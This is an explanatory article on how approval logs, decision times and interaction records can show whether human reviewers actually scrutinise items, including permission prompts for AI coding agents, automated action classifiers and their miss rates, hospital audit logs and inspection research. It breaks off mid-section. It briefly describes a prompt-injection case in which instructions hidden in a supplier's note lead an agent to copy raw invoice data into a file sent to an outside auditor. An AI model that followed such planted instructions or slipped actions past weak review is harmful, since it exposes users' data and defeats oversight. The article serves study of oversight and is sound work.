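# Decision time, dwell time and interaction records as measures of reviewer scrutiny

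## What approval records show and what they leave out

An approval record is the entry a computer system stores when a person accepts or rejects an item. Hospital software stores one when a doctor overrides a warning about a drug combination, and a program that runs an AI agent stores one when its user lets the agent carry out an action. The records contain the decision and its time, and sometimes traces of what the person opened or where they looked. Managers, auditors and safety teams often treat them as evidence that a person checked the item, but anyone who relies on the records has to infer whether that person evaluated it.

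### One request and its log line

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit software files and run commands on a developer's computer. Partway through a task, the agent stops to ask permission to run a command or change the code, and the developer approves or rejects the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, call this a runtime permission request.

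Suppose that a developer is using Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, and the agent proposes the command `python3 setup.py`. A box appears with the command and a few choices, among them "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind, and "No". The developer presses "Yes". If the organisation collects usage logs, the click leaves an entry like the following invented one, which uses field names from the documentation of Anthropic:

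```
event.name        tool_decision
event.timestamp   2026-11-24T10:42:07Z
tool_name         Bash
decision          accept
source            user_temporary
```

"Bash" means that the action was a shell command, and "user_temporary" means that a person chose "Yes" at a prompt. The entry also identifies the user and the session. It omits the command unless an administrator has turned on detailed logging. It does not record when the prompt appeared, so it does not show how long the developer took to decide. Claude Code can record how long it waited for a decision, but only in a separate tracing feature that is off by default. According to Anthropic, the equivalent log entry for Cowork, another of its agent products, also records the time, the tool name, the decision (accept or reject) and its source.

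An "accept" in such a log may not come from a person. The source "config" marks calls that ran without a prompt because of a saved rule, a permission the user granted earlier in the session, or the active permission mode. Counting accepts without separating them by source therefore credits reviewers with approving actions they never saw.

### How permission prompts work in late 2026

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. They note that a single task, such as restructuring an application's login code, can set off dozens of approval prompts. Products differ in what triggers a prompt. Anthropic says that Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI's agent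 Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to do something outside it. Users can approve such an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

Many products now use an automated check in place of a human reviewer. In OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, a second agent assesses requests that cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar change for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from 14 August. A second model, called a classifier, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code returns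 to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By November the built-in default covered terminal sessions on every plan, though organisations with the company's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

Users had already removed many prompts themselves. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a hand-made rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Both change which requests reach a person. Approval rates from before and after a switch to automated checks cover different sets of requests, so a difference between them is not evidence that reviewers have become more or less careful.

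### Scrutiny, catch rate and false-alarm rate

Scrutiny means evaluation that would have changed the decision if the item had been bad. A developer who reads a harmless command carefully and one who only glances at it both press "Yes", so their approvals look the same. The difference would appear only if the command were bad. Because scrutiny is hard to observe, people who want to measure it usually record a proxy, an easily recorded substitute such as seconds on screen or the approval rate.

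A reviewer can read an approval prompt attentively and still be unable to scrutinise the action if the prompt omits the facts that matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A developer can't learn what that code does by rereading the command.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all in order, but the violation lies in how the file was made several steps earlier.

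Two rates describe how well reviewers separate bad items from good ones. The catch rate is the share of bad items they reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items they reject. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and one who rejects at random rejects bad and good items equally often. Hossain and colleagues measured both rates in an experiment with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, which showed only a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones, for a catch rate of 45.0% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The gap between the two rates shows that participants could tell unsafe requests from harmless ones to some extent.

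Software that stands in for the reviewer can also block acceptable actions and miss bad ones, and reducing one error often increases the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier whose first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A second stage, which re-examined whatever the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the test included only 52 bad actions, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

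### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

Two hypothetical reviewers, Ana and Ben, each receive the same 100 requests, three of which are bad. Ana reads every request and rejects the three bad ones. Ben presses "Yes" as soon as each approval box appears, except three times, when the box interrupts his typing and he accidentally presses "No" on a harmless request.

| | Ana, who reads | Ben, who does not |
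|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Bad requests rejected (catch rate) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Good requests rejected (false-alarm rate) | 0 of 97 | 3 of 97 |

A summary of the log shows 97 accepts and 3 rejects for each reviewer. If all 100 requests had been harmless, neither reviewer would have a catch rate, and nothing discovered later could distinguish them.

A short formula shows why. Let *b* be the share of bad items, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

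approval rate = 1 − *f* − *b*(*c* − *f*).

The catch rate is multiplied by *b*, the share of bad items, so it barely affects the approval rate when bad items are rare. If one request in a hundred is bad and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests approves 97.1% of all requests, and one who catches 10% approves 97.9%. The mix of items, however, can change the approval rate a lot even if the reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same. Participants with the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 73% of all requests. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, they would have approved 91% if only one request in a hundred had been unsafe.

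Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% in its earlier account of auto mode, and suggests that many users click reflexively. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents before it starts work. This comparison gives the claim only some support, because users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and can then say what to change. Many of those rejections may therefore be revisions by people who saw no danger.

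OpenAI's automated reviewer shows that a very high approval rate can go together with a high catch rate. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7, an approval rate of 99%. That is higher than the human rate, and tiredness cannot explain it because the reviewer is automated. On artificial test cases, the same system stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that came from instructions planted by an attacker. Artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the comparison establishes only that a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still check it.

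Reflexive approval may still be common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The sample was not intended to be representative, but the result suggests that how carefully someone does one kind of review is a poor guide to how carefully they do another. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, report that how closely people look varies with trust, time pressure and the consequences of the action, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

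### Four kinds of signal

Since the decision alone is uninformative, anyone looking for scrutiny has to add other evidence.

- Decision time is the time from the moment an item is shown to the reviewer until the reviewer responds.
- Interface events are records of opening, scrolling, expanding and clicking, which indicate what could have been in view.
- Gaze is the record from an eye tracker of where the eyes rested and for how long.
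- Outcomes are the reviewer's decisions on items whose right answer somebody knows, either because a fault came to light later or because a tester planted it.

Time, interface events and gaze are indirect measures of scrutiny. Whether reviewers catch bad items is more direct evidence, but in live work bad items are rare and often go unnoticed. Researchers therefore plant them, as Anthropic did in a study with 1,053 paid testers.

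An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how much outcome data can add to an approval log. In the study, 113 participants without a software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for kinds of consequence such as spending money or deleting something. In that group, 148 of the excess actions ran, 133 of them after a participant approved them at a prompt. An ordinary log would record those 133 as valid human approvals. Yan could identify them as failures of control because the script fixed in advance which actions the task covered. Even so, users don't always object to actions outside the task, and some of the 133 approvals may have been deliberate.

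### Necessary and sufficient signs

Adequate time on screen is at most a necessary sign of scrutiny. A reviewer who approves a forty-line script half a second after it first appears anywhere has not read it. But an item that stayed in view long enough to be read, by whatever minimum time one sets, may have done so while the reviewer was on the telephone. The reviewer may also have read every word and misjudged it, so time on screen cannot establish that they would have caught an error.

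A long enough decision time is a necessary sign of scrutiny only if the reviewer had no earlier chance to evaluate the item. A developer who has approved the same test command forty times that week recognises it at a glance, and one who has followed the agent's work may know what it will ask before the approval box appears. In such cases the reviewer did evaluate the request, but before timing began.

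A fast decision suggests that the reviewer was careless only if the item was new to them and too long to judge in the time taken. Inferring care from a slow decision requires that the reviewer spent the recorded time on the item and that the effort improved the judgement. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides early evidence on both inferences because it compared four designs of the approval screen.

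| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The fastest design had the lowest catch rate, which fits the first inference. But the slower designs also gave people more information, so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra time. The slowest design did not have the highest catch rate. People who saw the same facts in a better arrangement decided about five seconds sooner and caught somewhat more, although the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals, 7.9 percentage points, has an uncertainty range that includes zero. The decision times are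 group medians, so they don't show whether the quick decisions within any one group were the wrong ones.

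## Measuring the time a reviewer spends on an item

To find out whether a reviewer's quick decisions were the wrong ones, an analyst needs to know how long each decision took. An approval system may store only the times of the request and the response, and most of the interval between them may have passed before the reviewer saw the request.

### Dividing the elapsed time

Suppose that an agent asks a developer to approve a change to a 40-line script, and that the review tool writes this invented log:

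```
10:00:00  request_created
10:41:58  request_opened
10:42:00  content_displayed
10:42:06  file_expanded
10:42:18  scrolled
10:42:25  scrolled
10:46:47  scrolled
10:46:54  scrolled
10:47:00  approve_clicked
```

The elapsed time is 47 minutes, but the request sat unopened for almost 42 of them. Once the script appeared, the developer worked on it for 25 seconds, did nothing that the tool recorded for more than four minutes, then worked for another 13 seconds and approved the request.

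| Part | Starts when | Ends when | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue time | The agent submits the request | A reviewer opens it | 41 min 58 s |
| Opening | The reviewer opens the request | The content appears | 2 s |
| Active review | The content appears, or the reviewer resumes work | The reviewer stops or decides | 38 s, in two spells |
| Interruption | The reviewer stops | The reviewer resumes | 4 min 22 s |
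| Final click | The reviewer presses the button | The same moment | None |

The decision time here is five minutes, from 10:42:00 to 10:47:00, including the interruption. The wait recorded by Claude Code's optional tracing feature also includes interruptions, because the prompt stays open whatever the developer is doing. The final click can have two timestamps, because a browser can record the press while a server records when the response arrives, which may be later on a slow connection.

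Calling the 4 minutes 22 seconds an interruption is a guess, because the log would look the same whether the developer was on the phone or was carefully reading all 40 lines without touching the mouse.

### Idle cutoffs

Analysts usually handle such cases with an idle cutoff, the longest gap between two recorded actions that they still count as work. The developer's active time is 38 seconds with a 30-second cutoff, but five minutes, nearly eight times as long, with a 5-minute cutoff, because the silent gap then counts as work.

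The analyst also has to decide what to do with a gap that exceeds the cutoff. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, which estimated how long clinicians spent in electronic health records, left out every gap longer than five minutes. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, used a one-minute cutoff and credited the first minute of each longer gap to the activity that came before it. Applied to the invented log, the two rules give these active times:

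| Idle cutoff | Longer gaps left out | Longer gaps credited up to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 s | 30 s |
| 30 seconds | 38 s | 68 s |
| 1 minute | 38 s | 98 s |
| 5 minutes | 300 s | 300 s |

The five-second cutoff produces an active time of zero because every gap after the script appeared is at least six seconds long. Someone reading a script can go six seconds without scrolling, so a cutoff shorter than the time needed to read one screenful excludes careful reading. A much longer cutoff counts time spent on telephone calls as review. An analyst who reports an active time should state the cutoff and the crediting rule, and recalculate with at least one other cutoff. If a reviewer looks careless under one cutoff and diligent under the other, the analyst can't tell from the log which impression is right.

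### What hospital audit logs show about cutoffs

Most of the research on these choices comes from hospitals. Certified electronic health record systems must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a patient's record. The log's original purpose was to catch improper access, but researchers and managers now use it to estimate how long clinicians work in the record.

Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies from July 2019 to December 2021. Of the 58 that reported a duration of active use, only 34 defined the term. Studies based on the software companies' figures used either Epic's five-second inactivity cutoff or Cerner's rule, which accepts gaps of up to 45 seconds and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Studies with their own measures used cutoffs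 between 30 seconds and five minutes. Only five of these studies used the same definition of active use and the same unit, such as time per day, as another study in the group.

Only eight of the studies reported any validation, mostly of other quantities such as duty hours or which clinician treated which patient. Seventeen warned that the logs may undercount use, for example when a clinician reads without clicking.

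Sinha and colleagues carried out one of the rare direct checks, comparing audit logs with screen recordings of 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit over 91 clinician-days. Total logged-in time agreed closely, with a median of 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings. Active time differed much more, with a median of 10 minutes a day in the logs, using the one-minute cutoff, and 47 in the recordings.

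The two sets of active times still had a correlation of 0.72, so clinicians with more active time in the logs generally had more in the recordings too. That may be enough to compare busy days with quiet ones, but it is a poor basis for judging whether somebody had time to read a particular item, which depends on the actual number of seconds. The recordings also overstate active time, because the researchers counted a clinician as inactive only if the pause ended in an automatic lockout, which took between 5 and 15 minutes depending on the workstation. The true figure therefore probably lies between 10 and 47.

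A cutoff also can't be carried over from one log to another. In *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023) looked for the cutoff at which times calculated from the raw logs of 242 primary care physicians best matched Epic's own figures. The best cutoff ranged from 90 to 360 seconds depending on the kind of work, even though Epic's cutoff is five seconds. A likely reason is that Epic's figures draw on every keystroke and mouse movement, whereas the raw log records only actions the system treats as events. A log with fewer events needs a longer cutoff.

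Education researchers have the same difficulty with students' online work, where the cutoffs are even longer. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) notes that there is no set rule for choosing a cutoff and that earlier studies often borrowed a 30-minute one from each other. In *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020), a study of homework in one university course, each half-hour change in the cutoff changed the estimated average working time by about 25%.

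There are better ways to choose a cutoff than copying one. The 2025 study based its cutoff on the time a student had for each task, about 25 minutes. Rushkin (2018), in *Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model*, estimated working time from the distribution of the gaps between each user's clicks, without imposing one cutoff on everybody. For approvals, the most convincing method would be to record a sample of reviewers' screens, with their agreement, and find the cutoff that best matches the recordings, which is the method Sinha and colleagues used as their check.

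### Tabs, windows, batches and clocks

Some errors arise before anyone chooses a cutoff. A request that opens in a background tab may have a "displayed" entry although nobody has seen it. A web page can detect when its tab becomes hidden or visible, so a tool that logs those changes can stop the count while the reviewer is in another tab. In the invented log, a "hidden" entry at 10:42:25 would have shown that the developer left. The count keeps running, however, if the page stays visible on a second monitor while the reviewer works on the first. Scroll and cursor events, which a later section covers, reduce the uncertainty a little further.

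Time can be counted more than once when a reviewer has several windows open. If four requests are open side by side for ten minutes, timing each one separately records forty minutes of review. In the hospital that Sinha and colleagues studied, logging in at a second workstation ended the timing of the earlier session. A review tool can similarly run one clock per reviewer and credit each second only to the request in use. If a reviewer's active times within one hour add up to more than sixty minutes, the tool is counting some seconds more than once.

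When a reviewer approves a batch of twenty requests with one click after two minutes, no individual request has a decision time. Recording two minutes for each overstates the total review time twentyfold, and recording six seconds for each assumes that the reviewer divided the time evenly, which probably didn't happen. The analyst should record the two minutes as the time for the whole batch, unless the log shows which requests the reviewer opened. Requests approved by a saved rule have no reviewer, so their times should be left blank. Zeros would make the reviewers look faster than they were.

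The same item can also appear several times. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, timed how long staff at seven cancer clinics took to respond to a pop-up reminder to ask patients about smoking. Per patient visit, staff spent an average of 53 seconds completing the reminder and 52 seconds postponing it. The 52 seconds could include several short displays, because a postponed reminder came back after ten minutes or when somebody reopened the chart. An analyst should add the displays together to measure the total time staff spent on the reminder, but time each display separately to judge whether people read it.

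A tool's log does not record review done outside the tool. A developer may study a change in a code editor, discuss it with a colleague, and then open the approval page only to press the button. Sinha and colleagues could not count work on the phone and tablet versions of the health record, or articles that a doctor looked up elsewhere. Because the missing time makes careful reviewers look careless, anyone who sees a very short active time should ask the reviewer about it before drawing a conclusion.

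Clock errors matter most when the start and end of an interval are recorded on different machines. If a server records the display at 10:42:00 and the reviewer's laptop, whose clock is 20 seconds slow, records an approval 38 seconds later, the decision appears to have taken 18 seconds. If the laptop were 40 seconds slow, the approval would seem to come before the display. A negative time is easy to spot as an error, but a fast clock adds seconds that look plausible. Taking both timestamps on the reviewer's own machine, from a counter that ignores corrections to the clock, avoids the problem.

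A log could give an accurate average for a department and still mislead someone investigating one approval, because errors that cancel out in the average remain in the individual records. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged times with an observer's notes on 101 clinic visits. For physician login times, the average difference was close to zero, but the standard deviation of the differences was more than seven times as large.

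### What "Habituation at the Gate" measured

Confusing queue time with review time can change the meaning of a study. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who review code from AI agents check it less closely as they gain experience. They used a public dataset of agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they become part of a project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who had submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in date order and compared the earlier half with the later half. For comments, they compared the first and last tenths.

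| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median latency | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Inline comments per review (first and last tenths) | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts partly because a GitHub reviewer can comment without giving a verdict, and most of the reviews that weren't approvals were comments of this kind. Approval rates rose for 52% of the 400 reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

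Smaller changes are unlikely to explain why reviewers approved more, because the median size of the pull requests barely changed. A general loosening of standards is also unlikely, because in the same projects approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose.

The latency figure is much harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues define latency as the time from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review, so it includes queue time, interruptions and nights as well as the review itself. Suppose a reviewer leaves an early pull request for 3 hours 44 minutes and then studies it for ten minutes. The latency is 3.9 hours. If the same person leaves a later one for 13 hours 25 minutes and studies it for five, the latency is 13.5 hours, more than three times as long, although the reviewer spent half as much time on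 the code. If the later review had taken twenty minutes, the latency would have been almost the same. Latency can also include the agent's work, because when a reviewer looks at a pull request again after the agent has revised it, the time is still measured from the first version.

The researchers recognise much of this. They suggest that reviewers may have built up a backlog, put routine agent requests last, or received them at different times of day. They still conclude that requests spent longer in the queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting code. Their data don't record when a reviewer opened a pull request, so they measured neither time.

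The case for declining scrutiny consequently depends on the comments, which fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations:

- Reviewers learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust.
- A growing workload delayed reviews, and the delayed ones tended to end in approval.
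- Reviewers became used to approving and inspected less.

They favour habituation, the last of these, arguing that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Comments are a weak test of how closely a reviewer inspects, because people usually comment when they find a fault or have a question, so better code would produce fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Approvals also probably carry fewer comments than requests for changes, which would produce a negative correlation under any of the three explanations.

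The study has no measure of how good the agents' code was in each month, so it cannot separate habituation from justified trust. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers accept that the rise in approvals could be rational if the agents' code improved. Counts of defects found later in the approved code would help, as would active review times, which some companies already collect. Meta calls its version "eyeball time".

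### Making times comparable

Even a correct active time means little unless it is compared with the time that similar items take. Rule and colleagues found that studies of health records divided time by days, appointments, patients and eleven other units, which made their results hard to compare. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, which covered 200,081 physicians, expressed every time per eight hours of scheduled patient care so that part-time physicians would not seem unusually quick. For approvals, the relevant differences are the item's length, its type and who reviews it.

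Dividing review time by an item's length makes reviews of short items look more careful than equally careful reviews of long ones. If a reviewer needs ten seconds to get their bearings on any change and two seconds for each line, a 5-line change takes 20 seconds, or 4 seconds a line, and a 100-line change takes 210 seconds, or 2.1 seconds a line. The reviewer was equally careful with both, yet seems to have read the long one almost twice as fast. It is better to estimate the fixed time and the time per line from past reviews, and compare each new time with the predicted total.

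Item types should stay separate, because a shell command and a database change of the same length need different amounts of thought. Within a type, one common adjustment expresses a time as its distance from the average in standard deviations. Review times have a long tail of slow cases, so the calculation works better on their logarithms:

z = (ln *t* − *m*) / *s*

Here *t* is the active time, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of ln *t* for comparable items. For example, if *s* is 0.6 and 40-line changes typically take 95 seconds, the 38 seconds in the invented log gives a *z* of −1.5, which is quick but not extraordinary. With the same *s*, if short shell commands typically take 9 seconds, 38 seconds gives a *z* of 2.4, which is very slow.

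*ATIM* (2026), a study of response times in a simulated nuclear control room, applied this kind of adjustment separately to each task step and each participant group (students or operators). It then discarded extreme values, 19 of 567 trials, before building a model of normal response times. An analyst checking for missing scrutiny should flag extreme values but keep them, because an approval far faster than normal is what the analyst is looking for.

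Adjusting for the reviewer needs the most care. Comparing each person with their own past accounts for differences in reading speed, but it would miss Ben, the hypothetical reviewer who approves everything as soon as the box appears. He is always about as fast as he was before, so his *z* against his own history would stay near zero. He stands out only when compared with other people reviewing the same type of item, but that comparison penalises anyone who recognises a familiar command at once. Recording how often each reviewer has already approved an identical item lets the analyst compare first encounters with first encounters, and repeats with repeats.

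## How much more reviewers catch when they have more time

Comparable review times show who was unusually quick, but not how much more they missed as a result. Researchers have studied the effect of speed on accuracy for decades in factories, airports and radiology departments, where people look for faults that are hard to see. The same person on the same task usually makes more errors when working faster, a tendency called the speed-accuracy trade-off. How much accuracy falls depends on how much time the person had to begin with.

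### A model of visual search

The usual model in industrial inspection comes from the engineer Colin Drury and his colleagues. Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe an inspector looking for a fault on part of an aircraft. The inspector's eyes pause about three times a second. During each pause, or fixation, the inspector can detect a fault only in a small area around the line of sight, called the visual lobe. Inspectors rarely follow a strict pattern, and researchers can predict their results well by assuming that each fixation lands at random, as though the inspector did not remember where they had already looked.

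On that assumption, a fault that is still undetected has the same chance of coming to light in every second of search. The chance of finding it by time *t* therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of finding the fault = *p*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

- *t* is the time spent searching.
- *T* is the mean search time, the average time it takes to come across a fault that the inspector is able to recognise.
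- *p* is the chance that the inspector would recognise the fault given unlimited time.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Drury and Watson's own equation is only the part in brackets, which covers the search. The factor *p* allows for faults that the inspector looks at but misjudges.

The mean search time depends on the item and the inspector. It equals the length of one fixation, multiplied by the size of the item relative to the visual lobe, and divided by the chance of noticing a fault that falls inside the lobe. If a fixation lasts a third of a second, the item is 30 times as large as the lobe, and the inspector notices half the faults inside it, *T* is 20 seconds. With *p* = 0.9, the model gives these results:

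| Time spent searching | Share of faults found |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 35% |
| 20 seconds | 57% |
| 40 seconds | 78% |
| 80 seconds | 88% |
| 120 seconds | 90% |

An inspector who searches for 40 seconds instead of 10 finds more than twice as many faults, but searching for 120 seconds instead of 80 adds little more than one percentage point to the share found. Better lighting, less clutter, a smaller search area or a more systematic search would shorten *T*, so the inspector would find more in the same time. Drury and Watson report that people can learn to search more systematically.

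### Why the curve flattens

In the example, the inspector misses one fault in ten however long they look. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger give different reasons for the misses on each part of the curve. While the curve is rising, inspectors miss faults mainly because they haven't found them yet. Once it is flat, they miss faults because they don't have enough information to judge correctly, and more time doesn't help.

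The plateau can be very low for approval prompts. If a command such as `python3 setup.py` runs a dangerous script, *p* is close to zero for a reviewer who sees only the command. Showing the script would raise *p*, and highlighting the lines that delete files would shorten *T*.

Ghylin and colleagues tested the model on 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of passenger bags, half of them containing a home-made bomb. They fitted the model's curve to each screener's response times, and it accounted for about 80% of the variation on average. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because a running total of bombs found must rise and then level off, whatever the screener is doing. The screeners also set their own pace, so the fit doesn't establish how many bombs they would have found with less time.

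An experiment on laboratory search bears on that gap. In *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, Drury and Forsman (1996) gave twelve practised people a computer search task and measured the speed-accuracy curve in two ways, by letting them search to completion and by fixing the time allowed. Only one of fifteen comparisons between the methods showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. Self-paced times therefore seem a reasonable guide to what happens under a time limit, at least for practised people on a simple task, though a study of twelve people could miss moderate differences.

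### Radiologists reading at double speed

The most direct way to measure how much more reviewers miss when they hurry is to have the same people work at two speeds. Sokolovskaya and colleagues did this with five senior radiologists in a pilot study published in 2015. According to Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting Speeds* (2015), the researchers collected 53 abdominal and pelvic CT scans and graded them by complexity. Each radiologist was randomly assigned 12 scans to report at normal speed and a separate 12 at double speed.

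The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The same people worked at both speeds, so differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the result.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple calculation puts the increase between 3 and 30 percentage points, and even that range assumes the 60 reports are independent, although each radiologist wrote 12 of them. The percentages are shares of all the scans, including any with nothing important to find, so they are not catch rates. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* notes that the researchers asked for a larger study at several hospitals. They also pointed out that a radiologist under pressure might put a complex case aside until later. People who can do that may lose less accuracy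 than people who have to keep going.

The 17-point rise in error from doubling the speed can't be assumed for other tasks. In the search model, cutting the time from 40 seconds to 20 lowers the share of faults found by 21 percentage points, but cutting it from 120 seconds to 60 lowers it by only four. The effect of haste on a particular group of reviewers therefore depends on where they are on the curve of faults found against time.

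### Why comparing fast and slow people is weaker evidence

Most studies of speed and accuracy compare people who happen to work at different speeds. People who are good at a task are often quick at it, and this can hide the trade-off or even reverse it. Suppose an expert and a novice both have *p* = 0.9, but the expert's mean search time is 5 seconds and the novice's is 20.

| | Expert | Novice |
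|---|---|---|
| Usual time per item | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Faults found at the usual time | 86% | 70% |
| Faults found in half that time | 70% | 47% |
| Faults found in twice that time | 90% | 86% |

An experienced reviewer and a novice would both miss more if they hurried, and the novice would catch much more by slowing down. But a manager who compared them at their usual speeds would conclude that faster reviewers catch more, because the experienced reviewer works faster and catches more.

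Ghylin and colleagues compared 82 airport screeners who had completed a computer training course, averaging 88 sessions of 20 minutes, with 334 who had not. The trained screeners took an average of 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb, against 9.1 seconds for the others, and scored about 50% higher at telling bombs from harmless bags. Researchers who didn't know about the training might have concluded that speed improves detection.

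The times were also about the same for wrong clearances as for correct ones. Untrained screeners took 9.5 seconds to clear a bag with a bomb in it and 10.0 seconds to clear a harmless one, while trained screeners took 8.9 and 8.4 seconds. The search model predicts something similar, because a person who has found nothing stops when they think they have looked long enough, whether or not there was something to find.

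Drury's *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* addresses the apparent conflict. When attention and time are the limit, people give up accuracy to gain speed, but changes to the system, such as training, can improve both. In the model, a reviewer who hurries moves back along their own curve, and training gives them a better curve.

Comparisons between people have produced mixed results. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers 4,862 CT scans of the colon, in which radiologists look for growths called polyps. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found slightly more polyps, but a 16% increase in time went with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. Timing only the normal scans keeps the extra minutes spent describing polyps from making radiologists who find more of them look slow. Colonoscopy researchers similarly time the withdrawal of the instrument when there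 was nothing to remove. An analyst of approvals can do the same by comparing times on approved items, since a rejection often includes time spent writing an explanation.

Imprecise times may partly explain the weak association. The researchers had no time recorded for the first scan of each day, which suggests they calculated times from the gap since the previous report. Such gaps include interruptions, and random errors in the times would make a real effect look smaller.

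Other studies found little or no connection between speed and accuracy. In a study by Thackray, described by the Flight Safety Foundation (1996), people's speed at inspecting simulated aircraft rivets was unrelated to their accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to contribute less to radiologists' errors than other human and technical factors. Neither result conflicts with Sokolovskaya's, because people who choose their own speed can adjust it to their skill and to the difficulty of the case. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin, quoted in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, warn that many of the published studies that did find a connection used too few radiologists and scans to generalise to the whole profession.

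### Patent examiners and their allotted hours

A much larger body of evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions qualify for patents. The office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion, so examiners at the top grade have about half the time of those at the bottom. On average, examiners spend 19 hours on an application.

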